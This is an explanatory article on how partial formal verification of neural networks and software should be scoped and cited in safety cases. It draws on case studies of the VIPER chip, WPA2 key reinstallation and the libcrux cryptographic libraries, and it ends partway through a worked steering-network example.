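# How to state and combine partial verification evidence in AI assurance arguments

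## What partial verification is and how it enters a safety argument

Formal verification of a neural network means proving, by computation, that the network has a stated property on every input in a mathematically defined set. The proofs current tools can produce are nearly always partial. For example, the set may contain only small neighbourhoods around a few hundred photographs, although the system will encounter millions of others, or only inputs in which two sensor readings vary and the rest are fixed. Engineers and regulators care about the much broader claim that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. A developer states and defends that claim in a document called a safety case. A partial proof can be used as evidence in the safety case, but how much it supports the claim depends on what connects the verified set to the rest of the system's use.

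### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a type of assurance case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) defines an assurance case as a convincing, reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system will do what it should in a stated application and environment. A claim is a statement that is either true or false; Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report or the output of a proof tool. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

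Two notations for safety arguments are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, represents claims as "goals", reasoning as "strategies" and references to evidence as "solutions". Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), the notation of the safety consultancy Adelard, is named after its three kinds of node.

GSN also has a symbol for context, which is important for partial proofs because a context limits the scope of the claim it is attached to and of the whole argument beneath that claim. For example, "the controller is safe" and "the controller is safe on dry roads below 50 km/h" need different evidence. Writing an argument in either notation does not check it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that a GSN diagram documents an argument that somebody asserts, and that drawing the diagram does not make the argument true.

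*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) gives an example of proofs being used in an assurance case. CopilotVerifier, the tool it describes, does most of its reasoning through queries to an automated solver, which human auditors find hard to follow. Its developers therefore use GSN to place each proof goal under the requirement it supports, and the same diagram can include the assumptions the verifier made.

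### From testing to proof

A test runs the network on one input and checks one output. Even after ten thousand tests, we can only infer what the network does between the tested inputs. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that testing gives no formal guarantee and lacks adequate measures of coverage. Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs at once. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) studies a neural network that steers a car. The verifier takes a camera frame and every blend of that frame with a disturbance, from none to full strength, and computes an interval that must contain every steering value the network could produce for those inputs.

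A computer obviously cannot run infinitely many images. The trick is to send a set through the network instead of a point, and the technique is called bound propagation. A toy network with two inputs is enough to do it by hand:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose outputs up to 0.25 count as safe, x2 is fixed at 0, and x1 can be anywhere in [0, 1].

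1. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0, 1].
2. Subtracting 1.5 gives [−1.5, −0.5].
3. ReLU never decreases, so the two ends of the interval are all one has to look at. Both go to 0, and the output is exactly 0.

Since 0 is below 0.25, the property holds at all of the infinitely many points in the set. This result is a certificate. The set it covers, called the verified set, is the line segment where x2 = 0 and x1 is between 0 and 1.

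Real layers work the same way with more arithmetic. A layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. The lowest possible z comes from pairing each positive weight with the lower end of its input's interval and each negative weight with the upper end. The highest comes from the reverse pairing. The resulting intervals pass through the ReLUs and become the inputs of the next layer. This method is called interval bound propagation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used it in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* to train networks that are easier to verify. It is the fastest and loosest of the main methods, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), because it keeps only the ends of each interval and discards how the quantities depend on one another. Tighter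 methods carry linear functions through the network and need more computation.

Whatever the method, the statement proved has the form

for all x in S, property P holds of f(x)

where f is the network or part of it. In the toy example S is the line segment and P is "at most 0.25".

### What a verifier can answer

A verifier can report that it has proved the property, that it has found a counterexample (a particular input in S that violates the property), or that the result is "unknown", which usually means that it ran out of time. The annual competition for these tools gives ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, zero for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

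The distinction between soundness and completeness explains the penalty. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete verifier always proves or disproves the property, given enough time. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete, as a second toy example shows. Let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x in [0, 1], so y is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each term the range [0, 1], ignores that the terms are equal, and bounds y by [−1, 1]. If the property to prove is that y stays within ±0.25, the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property is true. Splitting [0, 1] into quarters solves the problem. On each quarter, both terms range over the same interval of width 0.25, so their difference stays within ±0.25, and the four proofs together cover all of [0, 1].

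Splitting of this kind, called branch and bound, is what the strongest tools do. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties on the competition's main track and found counterexamples to another 1,182, out of 3,373 instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that does bound propagation without splitting, proved 544, though it also ran without a graphics processor. (The 3,373 are problems that people chose for a contest, so the winner's success rate is no measure of how much of any system's use it could verify.)

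An incomplete verifier fails to certify some properties that hold, but an unsound one can put a false premise into the safety case, where it will look just like a true one. SobolBox, another 2026 entry, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and searching, so the true range may be wider than its estimate. Its developer describes its "property holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. In a safety case, those answers are test evidence, regardless of how the output file labels them.

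Programs that implement sound algorithms can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample against eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner. The runner-up, vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with the AI system Claude, had none. Some of the competition's problems contain planted counterexamples to catch verifiers that claim to have proved something false. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that a proof that is sound for the mathematical model may still fail for the deployed program, because the program rounds its numbers.

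### Local robustness and certified accuracy

For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x0 with correct label c, within a radius ε, if it assigns c to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x0 by at most ε. The literature calls this set of images a ball around x0, although it is a box under this measure of distance. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps, which a person would hardly notice.

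Certified accuracy summarizes many such proofs as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves locally robust at the given radius. It is lower than ordinary accuracy, often much lower. One of the networks Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition correctly classifies 83.54% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but its certified accuracy at radius 2/255 is 66.04%.

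The verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on a further 6.58% of the images, so the network is robust on somewhere between 66.04% and 72.62% of them. A wider version of the same network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but the verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images, so it could be robust on as many as 74.61%. We can't tell from these numbers which network is more robust, because certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network.

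It is also a count over a test set. Each certificate covers one box around one image, so a new photograph has no certificate unless someone runs the verifier on it. Even then, if the correct label is unknown, the verifier can prove only that the network gives the same answer throughout the box, and that answer may be wrong.

### The ways a proof can be partial

The general form has three slots, S, P and f, and a proof can be narrow in any of them. All the examples in the table come from the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

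| What the proof restricts | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (S) | Boxes around 100 test images for each of two image classifiers | All other images |
| Dimensions (S) | An estimator of the remaining life of aircraft parts: 2 to 16 inputs vary, out of 400 or more | Changes in the remaining inputs |
| Kind of perturbation (S) | An indoor camera that shifts along one axis or turns about another | Other movements, changes of lighting |
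| Size of perturbation (S) | The same camera: shifts of about 0.00001 m, turns of about 0.00025 degrees | Any movement a person could see |
| Property (P) | ACAS Xu, 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision: six of the ten properties, each on one network only | Those six properties on the other networks |
| Component (f) | A small classifier that reads numerical encodings of sentences | The language model that produces the encodings |

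When a network controls something that moves, S is also restricted in time. A tool may prove that a car keeps a safe distance over some time horizon, but the proof does not cover what happens after that horizon.

In practice, a single result can have several restrictions. The steering study verifies only at every eighth control step along a lap, and only for a declared set of disturbances. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The proof covers only the closing of quotation marks on a declared set of prompts, and it applies to a circuit the researchers constructed, not to the original model's own mechanism. The researchers also kept a counterexample from outside the declared set, which is an unusually candid way to show where the proof stops applying.

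Some of these choices reflect mathematical convenience more than what is likely to happen. *Science of Safe AI* criticizes much robustness research for using narrow and artificial threat models, which bound the change to each pixel, when the disturbances that matter in practice come from rain, fog or somebody altering the scene. For example, a box of radius 2/255 is easy to specify as S, but it may not be a good model of fog.

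### Why developers do not simply verify everything

Running time is one obstacle. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, citing 2017 work by Katz and colleagues, that checking such properties is NP-hard, so running time explodes in the worst case with every known method. The four-way split above shows why. Cutting each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network into quarters makes 1,024 boxes, and doing the same to the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image makes a number of boxes with 1,850 digits. Good verifiers avoid most of this by splitting on the network's neurons, and only where they must, but larger networks have more neurons to split on. Verification has become faster. The first attempts on ACAS Xu took up to days per property, and some never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds. However, the largest network in that competition has 138 million parameters,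 and the properties posed for it start from changes to a single pixel.

A language model has too many possible inputs to list. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can look inside the model doesn't have to try them all, but it still needs a set of inputs with enough structure to describe.

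The other obstacle is that nobody can write P down, and faster computers would not change that. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, observes that fully specifying the correct output for every input is infeasible for all but trivial applications. To fully specify "detect a pedestrian in the road", engineers would have to define what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how far hidden behind a parked van, and how many missed frames in a row the car can tolerate. Describing the inputs is no easier in an open environment. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a mobile robot in an open work yard. If its engineers overlooked a type of moving object, the robot's evasive manoeuvres may be wrong for that object, even though it does exactly what they specified.

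Complete coverage is possible when both obstacles are absent. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers aircraft collision avoidance with a finite grid of inputs and a table that already holds the correct advice for each grid point. The developers run the network at every point and store the right answer wherever the network gets it wrong, so the combined system is correct on the whole grid. This method requires a complete table of right answers before training begins, and most people who use machine learning do so because they have no such table.

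### The gap between S and use

Burton's safety requirement for a learned system is that, for every input that meets the assumptions about the environment, the output meets the guarantees. This has the same form as a certificate, with S replaced by the whole operating domain. He adds that in practice nobody can prove this for all inputs, so it has to be inferred from the evidence in the safety case.

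Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call a step in an argument deductive if the supporting claims guarantee the conclusion, and inductive if they only make it likely. They want steps to be deductive wherever possible. This often requires a side-claim, an extra premise that makes the guarantee hold and needs evidence of its own.

Suppose the safety claim for the toy network is "in service, the output never exceeds 0.25". The certificate covers x2 = 0 and x1 in [0, 1], so the side-claim needed to make the step from certificate to safety claim deductive is "in service, x2 is always 0 and x1 always lies between 0 and 1". If the hardware holds x2 at 0, the developer can establish the side-claim by citing the circuit diagram. If x2 can vary at all, the side-claim is false. The certificate remains true, but it provides no support for inputs where x2 is not 0. This gap is easier to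 miss with three thousand inputs than with two, and readers have mistaken even flawless proofs for proofs of broader claims. Because the safety claim covers all use and the proof covers only S, the safety case has to justify the step from S to all use.

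## Three proofs that were read too broadly

People have described a microprocessor, the standard Wi-Fi security protocol and a pair of cryptographic libraries as mathematically proved. Proofs existed in all three cases, and outsiders later compared them with what people believed about the products. None of the three contains a neural network, but the same mistakes can occur in any safety case that cites a proof. For each case, the public record is detailed enough to establish what the proof covered, what people said or believed, what went wrong, and how the belief differed from the proof.

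### VIPER: a chain of proofs with links missing

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence research station, designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for systems in which a computer error could kill someone. Its designers kept it simple. VIPER has no interrupts, and it halts on an illegal instruction, an arithmetic overflow or a memory that fails to respond in time. They also wanted a proof that the circuit carries out its instructions correctly.

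Their plan was to describe the chip at four levels of detail and prove that each level correctly implements the one above it:

1. The top level is a function that takes the contents of the registers and memory and returns what they will be after one instruction.
2. The major-state machine divides an instruction into phases, such as fetching it or reading memory.
3. The block level describes the main subsystems, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit.
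4. The gate level is the circuit that the manufacturers build.

If every link holds, the gates implement the top level. If one link is missing, the other proofs don't connect the gates to the specification.

In 1988 Viper Technologies Ltd advertised VIPER as the first microprocessor on sale whose formal specification came with "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Two RSRE scientists had made much the same claim in an engineering journal the year before. Brock and Hunt reviewed the evidence for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991). They interviewed the design team, read the documents and found that nobody had completed the chain of proof from the specification to the chip.

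| Link | Work done | State in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major state | A hand proof at RSRE, then a machine-checked proof by Avra Cohn of Cambridge University | Cohn's proof is complete; she had found errors in the major-state description that invalidated the hand proof |
| Major state to block level | None | Abandoned in favour of a direct link from the top level |
| Top level to block level | Cohn derived what the block level computes for every type of instruction | Nobody proved that these results match the top level |
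| Block level to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | No proof that the patterns cover every case |

Cohn's completed proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences. But it adds nothing to the case for the chip, because no proof connects the major-state machine to any level below it.

Cohn's attempt to link the top-level and block-level descriptions directly stopped one step short. For an addition, the top-level description cuts a 34-bit result down to 32 bits, while the block-level description cuts down a 33-bit one. An engineer can see that the two agree, but proving it would have required a library of proved facts about strings of bits, which nobody had written. For other instructions, the agreement was much less obvious. Cohn ran out of resources and gave her results to the designers, who read them and found no obvious errors. She warned that people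 should be very careful about calling the block model verified, since it had "only been analyzed" and inspected.

The link from blocks to gates depended on a shortcut in the simulation. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one run with the other input marked "unknown" covers two cases. Used with care, this is as good as trying every input, but it becomes impractical for wide arithmetic circuits. For the carry output of an n-bit adder, the number of patterns grows in proportion to 2^(n+2), so going from 4 bits to 32 multiplies the work by about 270 million. RSRE therefore divided the 32-bit arithmetic unit into eight 4-bit slices and checked the slices. The whole unit is correct only if the logic that passes carries between the slices is also correct, and RSRE had only a conventional engineering argument for that logic.

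Even if every link in the chain had been completed, the proof would have shown only that the gates match a top-level specification that omits several of the chip's safety features. The top-level function has no inputs from outside the processor, so it cannot define what should happen on a reset or a memory timeout. It also has no definition of a signed number, although the informal specification requires the chip to halt when signed arithmetic overflows.

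As far as Brock and Hunt report, none of this produced a faulty chip. John Kershaw, who led the project, wrote in a foreword to their review that informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips had left his team confident in the implementation. RSRE had also repeated the gate-level check on a later version with a better tool, which confirmed everything except some comparators with too many inputs to analyse. (Brock and Hunt were not entirely neutral. Their company, Computational Logic, had verified a processor of its own, and they compare VIPER with it throughout. But Cohn, who did the most rigorous work on VIPER, had reached a similar conclusion.)

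The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described the resulting lawsuit in *Nature* in 1991. Charter Technologies, a small company licensed to exploit VIPER, had sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the claims of proof misrepresented the chip. The ministry contested this. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

Cohn took up that question in a 1989 paper on the notion of proof in hardware verification. A proof relates two descriptions. No theorem prover can establish that the higher-level description captures what the designers intended, or that the lower-level one matches a physical chip, because intentions and chips are not mathematical objects. Kershaw accepted the point about chips, writing that devices wear out and break and that "ultimately physics makes its own rules".

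### WPA2: two sound proofs and an unstated condition

The gap in WPA2 is harder to see than VIPER's, because the relevant proofs were finished and correct. WPA2 protects the traffic between a device and a Wi-Fi access point. In its four-way handshake, the two sides exchange four messages to confirm that both know the network's secret and to agree on a fresh session key. An encryption protocol then uses that key on every packet.

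Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved in 2005 that the WPA2 handshake keeps the session key secret and ensures that each side is communicating with the other. Jakob Jonsson had already proved in 2002 that CCM, the encryption mode that WPA2 uses with the AES cipher, protects data as long as no nonce repeats under the same key. A nonce is a number used to encrypt a single packet. WPA2 takes it from a packet counter so that it changes every time.

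With a secure handshake and secure encryption, it was natural to think that WPA2 as a whole was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef of the Belgian university KU Leuven showed that it was not. The attack works like this:

1. The access point sends message 3 of the handshake. The device installs the session key, starts its packet counter and replies with message 4.
2. An attacker within radio range blocks message 4.
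3. The access point receives no reply, so it sends message 3 again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter.
5. The device encrypts its next packets with nonces that it has already used.

The encryption combines each message with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. It uses exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Suppose the stream is 0110. The message 1010 is then encrypted as 1100. If the device reuses the stream for the message 0011, the result is 0101. An eavesdropper who XORs the two encrypted messages gets 1001, because the stream cancels out. If the eavesdropper can guess that the first message was 1010, XORing it with 1001 gives the second message, 0011, without the key.

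The fault was worse on devices running Android 6.0 or a common Linux Wi-Fi client. A remark in the Wi-Fi standard suggests clearing the key from memory after installing it. When message 3 arrived again, these devices installed the cleared memory and encrypted their traffic with an all-zero key. The ordinary version of the fault can occur without an attacker if radio noise destroys message 4.

The attack does not reveal the session key or the network password, and it does not let anyone impersonate either side in the handshake, so everything He's team proved about the handshake is still true. Jonsson's theorem is also still true, because the attack violates its condition. Concluding from the two proofs that WPA2 protects the traffic also requires the side-claim that a device never installs the same key twice. Neither proof included this side-claim, because the model of the handshake ended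 before installation and the analysis of the encryption assumed unique nonces.

While finishing another paper, Vanhoef found the flaw by rereading the source code of the function that installs the key in the operating system OpenBSD and wondering what would happen if the function ran twice.

Manufacturers patched devices to install each key only once, but in 2018 Vanhoef published a way around the official countermeasure. This left open whether the patched protocol was secure. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a formal model that includes the handshake, the encryption, several other mechanisms and how they all interact. It was the first model detailed enough to reveal the key reinstallation attacks. With the countermeasures included, the researchers proved that the protocol design meets its security goals. The proof covers only the design, so a particular phone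 can still implement it badly.

### libcrux and hpke-rs: which parts had proofs

Cryspen, a company that specializes in verified software, develops two cryptographic libraries in Rust. The first, libcrux, includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standard algorithms for key exchange and digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers. The second, hpke-rs, which the messaging service Signal uses, encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust code into F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. Developers then try to prove that the code cannot crash and that it computes what a formal specification requires.

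Cryspen had done this for many of the core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but its marketing claims were broader. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen as saying that libcrux "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance".

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in the two libraries, nine of them in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography, and refers to Cryspen as CE Labs. The firm's later *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) reports five more bugs, in Cryspen's software for secure internet connections and a version of libcrux for small devices.

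#### Faults outside the proofs

The first fault to attract attention was that libcrux generated different keys from the same seed on two kinds of computer. Another researcher, Filippo Valsorda, reported it in November 2025. On processors that lack a particular instruction, libcrux used unverified replacement code that passed the wrong arguments, which corrupted everything calculated from the result.

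A fault in hpke-rs leads to the same failure as the Wi-Fi attack. The library kept its message counter in a 32-bit number and checked it against a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. According to RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), the counter would silently return to 0 after 2^32 operations, about 4.3 billion, and the library would start reusing nonces. RustSec, a database of vulnerabilities in Rust software, rates the fault as critical, with a score of 9.3.

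The signature check in libcrux had a fault that ordinary tests could easily miss. A verifier for ML-DSA must reject a signature if any number in one part of it is too large. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) gives the limit for the smallest version of the algorithm as 130,994. libcrux used 262,066 because of a doubled constant. The signature format cannot represent a number above 131,072, so the check could never fail. An honest signer never produces a signature that should fail the check, so a test that signs a message and verifies the result would still pass.

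#### Faults inside the specifications and proofs

The other four errors are more surprising because they were in the part of the project meant to provide the assurance. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes three of them.

The clearest concerns rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them. To expand a value y, an implementation multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. With whole-number division, this means adding half the divisor before dividing:

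correct result = ⌊(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). That is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and someone had apparently copied it. For d = 1 and y = 0, the correct result is 0, but the specification gives 832. The two formulas disagree on every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10. (Symbolic Software includes d = 11 in this list, which is wrong. For d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0.)

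The specification of ML-KEM encryption also left out a transformation, so it added numbers in two incompatible representations. A lemma about reading 12-bit values stated that they all fit in one bit, although they can be as large as 4,095. In ML-DSA, the definition of x times y multiplied x by itself.

None of these four errors made the running code wrong. For example, the Rust code for expanding numbers uses the correct formula. But it returns 0 where the specification gives 832, so no sound proof that the two match can exist, and nobody can have checked one.

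F* lets developers admit a module, which means accepting its proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software found that the default build settings admitted the slow modules and that nothing in the repository turned on full checking. The file with the false 12-bit lemma was in one of those modules. Cryspen's status page listed it as verified for correctness, but a comment at the top of the file gave a weaker status. Even a full check would not have caught the multiplication error, because the solver used unproved axioms that described correct multiplication instead of the faulty definition.

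#### Cryspen's position

On 12 February 2026, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded to the first findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), he writes that the guarantees for libcrux extend only to the verified modules. Users also have to trust the compiler, the system libraries, hax and F*, and developers have to review and test the unverified code. Libcrux is a pre-release library, and Cryspen documents what it has proved about each package. Cryspen does not guarantee that the compiled program is free of side channels, such as differences in running time that reveal a secret. Bhargavan advises potential users to ask the developers whether the library is mature enough for their purpose, and says that Cryspen has begun to revise its documentation to make these limits clearer.

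Bhargavan's main evidence that verification works is HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F*, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C connect the result to particular platforms. Over nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, which is just over 1% the size of the generated code. This record suggests that proofs can remove most bugs from the code they cover, and that reviewers are most likely to find the rest in the connecting code and the specifications.

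Bhargavan also wrote that no bugs had been found in libcrux's verified code so far, and invited people to look for some. Symbolic Software published all four specification and proof errors after that, so the post was not a response to them. The running code was correct, so the errors refute the statement only if "verified code" includes the specifications and proofs, in which case it was already false when Bhargavan made it. Cryspen could also say that admitted modules were never verified, but then its status page was wrong.

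The two sides also seem to disagree about whether Cryspen runs its proofs. Bhargavan says that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, while Symbolic Software says that the automated checks never cover the slow modules. Both could be right if the tool runs on every change but is set to admit those modules, because it would then report success without having checked them.

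They have argued about conduct too. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then adopted them four days later. Bhargavan asks reviewers to be constructive and patient. Cryspen has fixed several of the faults, which matters more to someone assessing the libraries. It issued an advisory about hpke-rs on 13 February (GitHub Advisory Database, *Bug fixes in hpke-rs, hpke-rs-rust-crypto*, 2026), and on 4 March it corrected the ML-DSA limit and a second fault in the signature check.

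#### Five types of failure and the comparison with AWS

Kobeissi sorts the thirteen vulnerabilities into five types of boundary failure. The boundary separates code with machine-checked proofs from code that people trust without them. The descriptions in the table follow Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, which summarizes Kobeissi's paper, and the examples come from Symbolic Software's posts.

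| Where the failure occurs | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform-specific instructions that behave differently from the model in the proof | The replacement for a missing processor instruction |
| Code that calls verified functions but omits a check or mishandles an error | A wrapper that crashes when a verified decryption function correctly reports an error |
| A specification that is consistent but lacks a constraint needed in practice | Signatures that an outsider can change into a second valid form, which can confuse a payment system |
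| Code that assembles verified parts into a complete function | A loop that checks the previous count when it should check the current one |
| The specifications and proofs themselves | The rounding constant in ML-KEM |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) also maintains a partly verified cryptographic library, AWS-LibCrypto. Working with the company Galois, AWS proved that certain C and assembly routines are free of memory errors and produce the same outputs as their specifications. Kobeissi finds all five types of gap there too, so careful projects can also have them, but AWS manages them differently. As Red Sky Alliance summarizes the comparison, AWS states that its proofs cover only portions of the library, checks them on every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms, which are a kind of scope statement. Peng (2024) had already devoted part of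 a talk, *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, to running and maintaining the proof checks before Kobeissi's criticism, so they were not a response to it.

#### When the translation is the problem

*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, April 2026) uses five small programs to show that the F* version of a program produced by hax does not always mean the same as the Rust version. The programs are demonstrations, not bugs in libcrux.

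In one of the programs, the code sets a bit to 1 and the next line has the prover assume that the bit is 0. The assumption has no effect on the running program, but in F* it contradicts the previous line. Since anything follows from a contradiction, F* then accepts every later claim about the function. Another program implements the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. The proof library specifies only that a rotation returns a 32-bit number, so the proofs would still succeed if a programmer wrote 15 instead of 16.

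The results also have limits. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) confirms that hax genuinely verifies simpler code, such as loops with fixed bounds and arithmetic with stated ranges. In the firm's experiments, F* rejected functions of this kind that violated their stated properties. An auditor therefore needs to know which Rust features a verified module uses, as well as whether its proofs pass.

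*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the translation from source code. AI agents proved security properties of Signal's own library from its machine code, the instructions that the processor runs. Their proofs connect the security of the protocol to the unmodified program. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, far too many for people to write by hand, and a computer checks all of them. But the result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that people have to trust, and a copied constant like the one in ML-KEM could be in any of those lines.

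### Five kinds of gap

These cases contain five kinds of gap between a proof and the claim people base on it. A single product can have several, as VIPER did.

- Unfinished proof: a step is missing, or nobody has run the check. Examples are VIPER's missing links and the modules that libcrux admitted.
- Wrong or missing property: the proof is complete, but it does not cover something that users need. VIPER's top-level description had no memory timeouts, and Kobeissi's proofs about ChaCha20 did not cover the size of the rotations.
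- Unproved combination: each part has a proof, but the whole also depends on how the parts fit together. WPA2 is the clearest example, and VIPER's arithmetic slices are another.
- Unverified surroundings: the fault is in code or hardware that the proof never covered, such as the message counter in hpke-rs.
- Wrong specification: the formal text does not match the standard or the intention behind it, as with the rounding constant in ML-KEM.

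More proof work can complete an unfinished proof, show that separate results hold together, or extend coverage to the verified system's surroundings. It will not reliably expose a missing property or a wrong specification, because the prover works from what people wrote down. Someone has to compare the written properties and specification with what the system is supposed to do.

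## Writing down exactly what was proved

A developer who cites a proof in a safety case should first write down what the proof covers, because the words "formally verified" don't tell a reader which specification, model and assumptions the proof uses. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but finds that people mean many different things by the phrase. AI now does much of the work of constructing proofs, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult part has become choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

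A scope statement has seven fields: the artifact and its version, the verified set, the property and its threshold, the assumptions, the tool and its settings, the counts of proved, refuted and undecided cases, and what the proof does not cover.

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

The artifact is the exact file of weights or compiled program that the verifier analysed. If the record omits the artifact's version, the proof seems to cover the next release, or the same software on another machine. The project behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, publishes a list of verified configurations because some properties are not available on every platform.

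A description of the verified set needs to include its quantifiers, the words "for every" and "there is". "Robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees" doesn't specify which images the developer rotated. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods, gives almost the same example but specifies the image, requiring that every rotation of one given image of a car by up to 5 degrees keep the label "car".

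A property can't be checked unless it has a threshold, and a threshold with no derivation is not much better, since the developer can pass the check by picking a large enough number.

Assumptions include everything the proof tool accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed an announcement of proofs about SP1, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The announcement lists standard assumptions, such as the correctness of the proof checker, and less common ones, such as the consistency of memory. The reviewers then made their own catalogue of what was assumed and proved in one exact version of the proof code. A reader can do this only if the developer publishes the code and identifies the version.

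A prover's settings can determine its verdict. In libcrux, the default build settings made the prover accept slow modules without checking them. A scope statement that listed the settings would have shown this.

Reporting the number of properties attempted alongside the number proved helps prevent selective reporting, since "we proved 40 properties" could mean 40 out of 40 or 40 out of 4,000. Refuted and undecided cases also need separate counts, because only the refuted ones are known failures.

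The last field states what the proof does not cover. Anything outside the verified set is uncovered by definition, but the field is still useful because readers assume a proof covers what they expect it to, as they did with WPA2. The list can't include everything outside the verified set, but a developer can go through the safety claim and write down each thing it mentions or implies that the proof leaves out.

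### The steering study

*Testing Between the Test Cases*, by Menuka Ghalan, Charles Rodgers and Zachary Asher of Western Michigan University, has enough detail to fill in every field. The researchers trained four small networks that read a camera image and output a steering command. All the driving took place in CARLA, an open-source simulator, on a highway loop and a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road. For each road, one network (clear-trained) learned from clear conditions only, and the other (mixed-trained) learned from clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

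#### Turning fog into a set

A verifier cannot work with "fog" until someone describes it mathematically. At each of 133 camera positions on the arterial road, called poses, the simulator renders the view twice, once clear and once in full fog. The researchers then define every image in between as a blend:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1

If a pixel has brightness 0.2 in the clear frame and 0.8 in the foggy one, its brightness at s = 0.5 is 0.5. All the pixels change together, so the verifier has one unknown number per pose instead of thousands. The researchers treat night and low sun the same way.

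#### The tolerance

The threshold comes from the width of the lane:

1. The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 m wide. A centred car therefore has (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m to spare on each side, or 2.19 feet.
2. A constant steering error δ at speed v turns a car with wheelbase L at the rate vδ/L. After T seconds the car has drifted sideways by v²T²δ/(2L).
3. The speed is 8.94 m/s (20 mph) and the wheelbase is 3.005 m. The researchers set T, the time an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane, to 1.85 seconds.
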